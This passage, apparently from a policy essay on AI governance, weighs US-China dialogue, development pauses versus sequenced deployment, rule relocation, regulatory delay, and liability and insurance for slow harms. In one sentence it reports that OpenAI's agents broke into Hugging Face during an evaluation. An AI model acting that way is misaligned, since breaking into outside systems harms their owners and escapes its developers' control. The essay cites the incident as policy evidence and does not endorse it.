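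The US and China have mainly committed to talking. In September they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.

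The Shenzhen summit produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that officials had still not settled the details of the alert channel on the day the leaders met. A working channel, like a reporting deadline for companies, could speed up the warning about an incident but not its discovery.

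Trump said at the same gathering that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A few days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligent systems and that researchers would have to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, according to VOA, but neither the essay nor her appeal binds any company.

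### Slowing everything or ordering it

Slowing development doesn't by itself change where people use AI. During a two-year pause in training new models, a hospital could still hand all its prescriptions to an existing model. The ordering rule does little about a model still inside its developer's network. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before anyone had deployed them to do that work.

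If a slowdown did reach deployment, it would help slow-feedback domains most. The table compares how much exposure grows before the first outcomes appear.

| Time until an outcome appears | Exposure doubles every 6 months | Exposure doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.12-fold | 1.06-fold |
| 1 year | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| 3 years | 64-fold | 8-fold |

Halving the speed of deployment makes almost no difference where errors show within a month, and it gives up some of the benefits there. Where outcomes take three years, it cuts growth over that period from 64-fold to 8-fold, a large improvement that still leaves most cases too recent to judge. Ordering deployment can hold back the domains where errors take longer to show and let the others continue, which is also why the economists prefer rules that differ by sector.

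A general slowdown is more useful when the danger comes from capability itself. A model that could help someone attack a power grid is still dangerous if its owner uses it only for bookings. A slowdown would also give regulators time to write rules for particular domains. The two approaches can work together, but a government that adopts one shouldn't assume it has the other.

### When rules move the risk elsewhere

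A strict rule in one country may push the work to another. Suppose a ban prevents 1,000 serious errors a year at home, but 40% of the work moves to a country where weaker checks double the error rate. That work then produces 800 errors abroad, so the total falls by only 200. If half the work moves, the total doesn't fall.

The best way to stop companies from avoiding a rule by relocating is to tie it to the people affected instead of the company's address. The EU's AI Act does this by covering foreign suppliers when people in the EU use their systems' output. Hospitals, roads and welfare offices are also hard to move. A company can still start where the law is friendliest, as Doctronic did in Utah. But strict rules can spread too. After California barred Waymo from its freeways, the company restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

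This reply is weakest for software, research and weapons, because these can cross borders or don't need to. For weapons, only an agreement between rivals addresses the problem, and the US and China haven't yet said what their agreement requires.

### When regulators are late as well

Regulators often learn about a harm no sooner than anyone else, and they may then need years to write a rule. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and still didn't have the necessary standards ready for 2026.

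*Social Control of Technological Risks* offers some encouragement from nuclear power and aviation. Nobody could reliably calculate the chance of a rare accident, because complex systems can fail in many ways and most operators never experience a disaster. Regulators and operators managed the risk anyway by building in several layers of protection, standardising designs and training, and learning from small failures. Relatively few organisations did the work, and they were technically competent, which made it easier to monitor. AI has few developers at the frontier but a huge number of users, so this approach suits data centres and model developers better than the many offices that use AI agents.

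A regulator that sequences deployment can also act before it knows what specific harm will occur. It may still miss deadlines, so the consequences of a delay matter. If the FDA is late, the device stays off the market. Under the EU's Omnibus, a delay postpones the duties while sales continue. A rule that lets deployment proceed automatically when nobody has checked the results protects people only if the regulator is on time.

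### What delay costs

A rule that blocks deployment by default can lead to avoidable deaths when the blocked system would have worked. Nuclear power illustrates this risk. According to estimates in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed about 13,200 Americans in 2010, more than three times the roughly 4,000 people expected to die early from radiation after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. People who delayed nuclear plants because they feared an accident, and burned coal instead, accepted a larger harm that was spread out and easy to overlook.

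The strongest reply is that a delay should produce evidence. Suppose a health service holds back an AI prescribing system for three years while a trial looks for side effects, and that the system, if sound, would prevent 500 deaths a year. Linking the trial's prescriptions to hospital and death records might reveal any problems after one year instead of three. The shorter delay would save 1,000 lives if the system is sound, and would still protect patients if it turned out to be harmful. Regulators can also make exceptions for people with no good alternative, as the FDA does when it lets seriously ill patients try unapproved treatments.

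This doesn't fully answer the objection. Some outcomes take ten years to appear, and record-keeping can't reveal them in one. A regulator then has to compare the known losses from waiting with a risk it can't measure, and a regulator that does this honestly will sometimes allow deployment early.

### Bringing late harms into present prices

Liability law and insurance could affect a company's deployment decisions before a slow harm appears. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) covers software, including AI, for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Claims normally expire after ten years, but someone whose injury was slow to appear has up to 25. A victim could therefore sue long after the AI Office had lost the power to impose a fine. The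 directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly refused loan.

The right to sue has little effect on a company that expects to pay damages only in the distant future, or expects to be gone by then. Asbestos diseases often take 20 to 50 years to appear. Johns-Manville, a major American manufacturer of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims against it.

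Compulsory insurance makes the company pay earlier. If the amounts in the two-firm game are in millions of dollars, a fully liable firm counts $12 million of harm due in ten years as about $3 million today. An insurer that earns 4% a year on its reserves would need about $8.1 million now to cover the same harm, before expenses. A premium that size would keep the second firm out of the market, but the first would still enter.

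An insurer can also require backups, spending limits and regular drills before it covers a system, and charge less to cover actions that people can undo. It has a reason to check that those safeguards are really in place, because it could lose money if they aren't. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and in a slow-feedback domain there may be none for years, which would make a harmful system look like a low risk.

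An "occurrence" insurance policy suits slow harms much better than a "claims-made" policy, because it covers harm that happened during the policy year, whenever the claim arrives. A claims-made policy covers only claims that arrive while it is in force, so the insurer can withdraw as soon as trouble appears. Insurers may refuse to sell occurrence policies, however. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard contracts many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

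Where insurers won't offer cover, a government could require a bond. The company would deposit $8 million and get it back in stages as the outcomes came in. This would encourage the company to find results sooner, for instance by paying for long-term follow-up. But someone else would have to collect the results, because the company could lose its deposit if they were bad.

These payments can't compensate for a disaster whose damages exceed the insurer's reserves, let alone one that leaves no one alive to claim. They also do little in war, because people can rarely sue a government over a strike and armed forces don't insure against choosing the wrong target.
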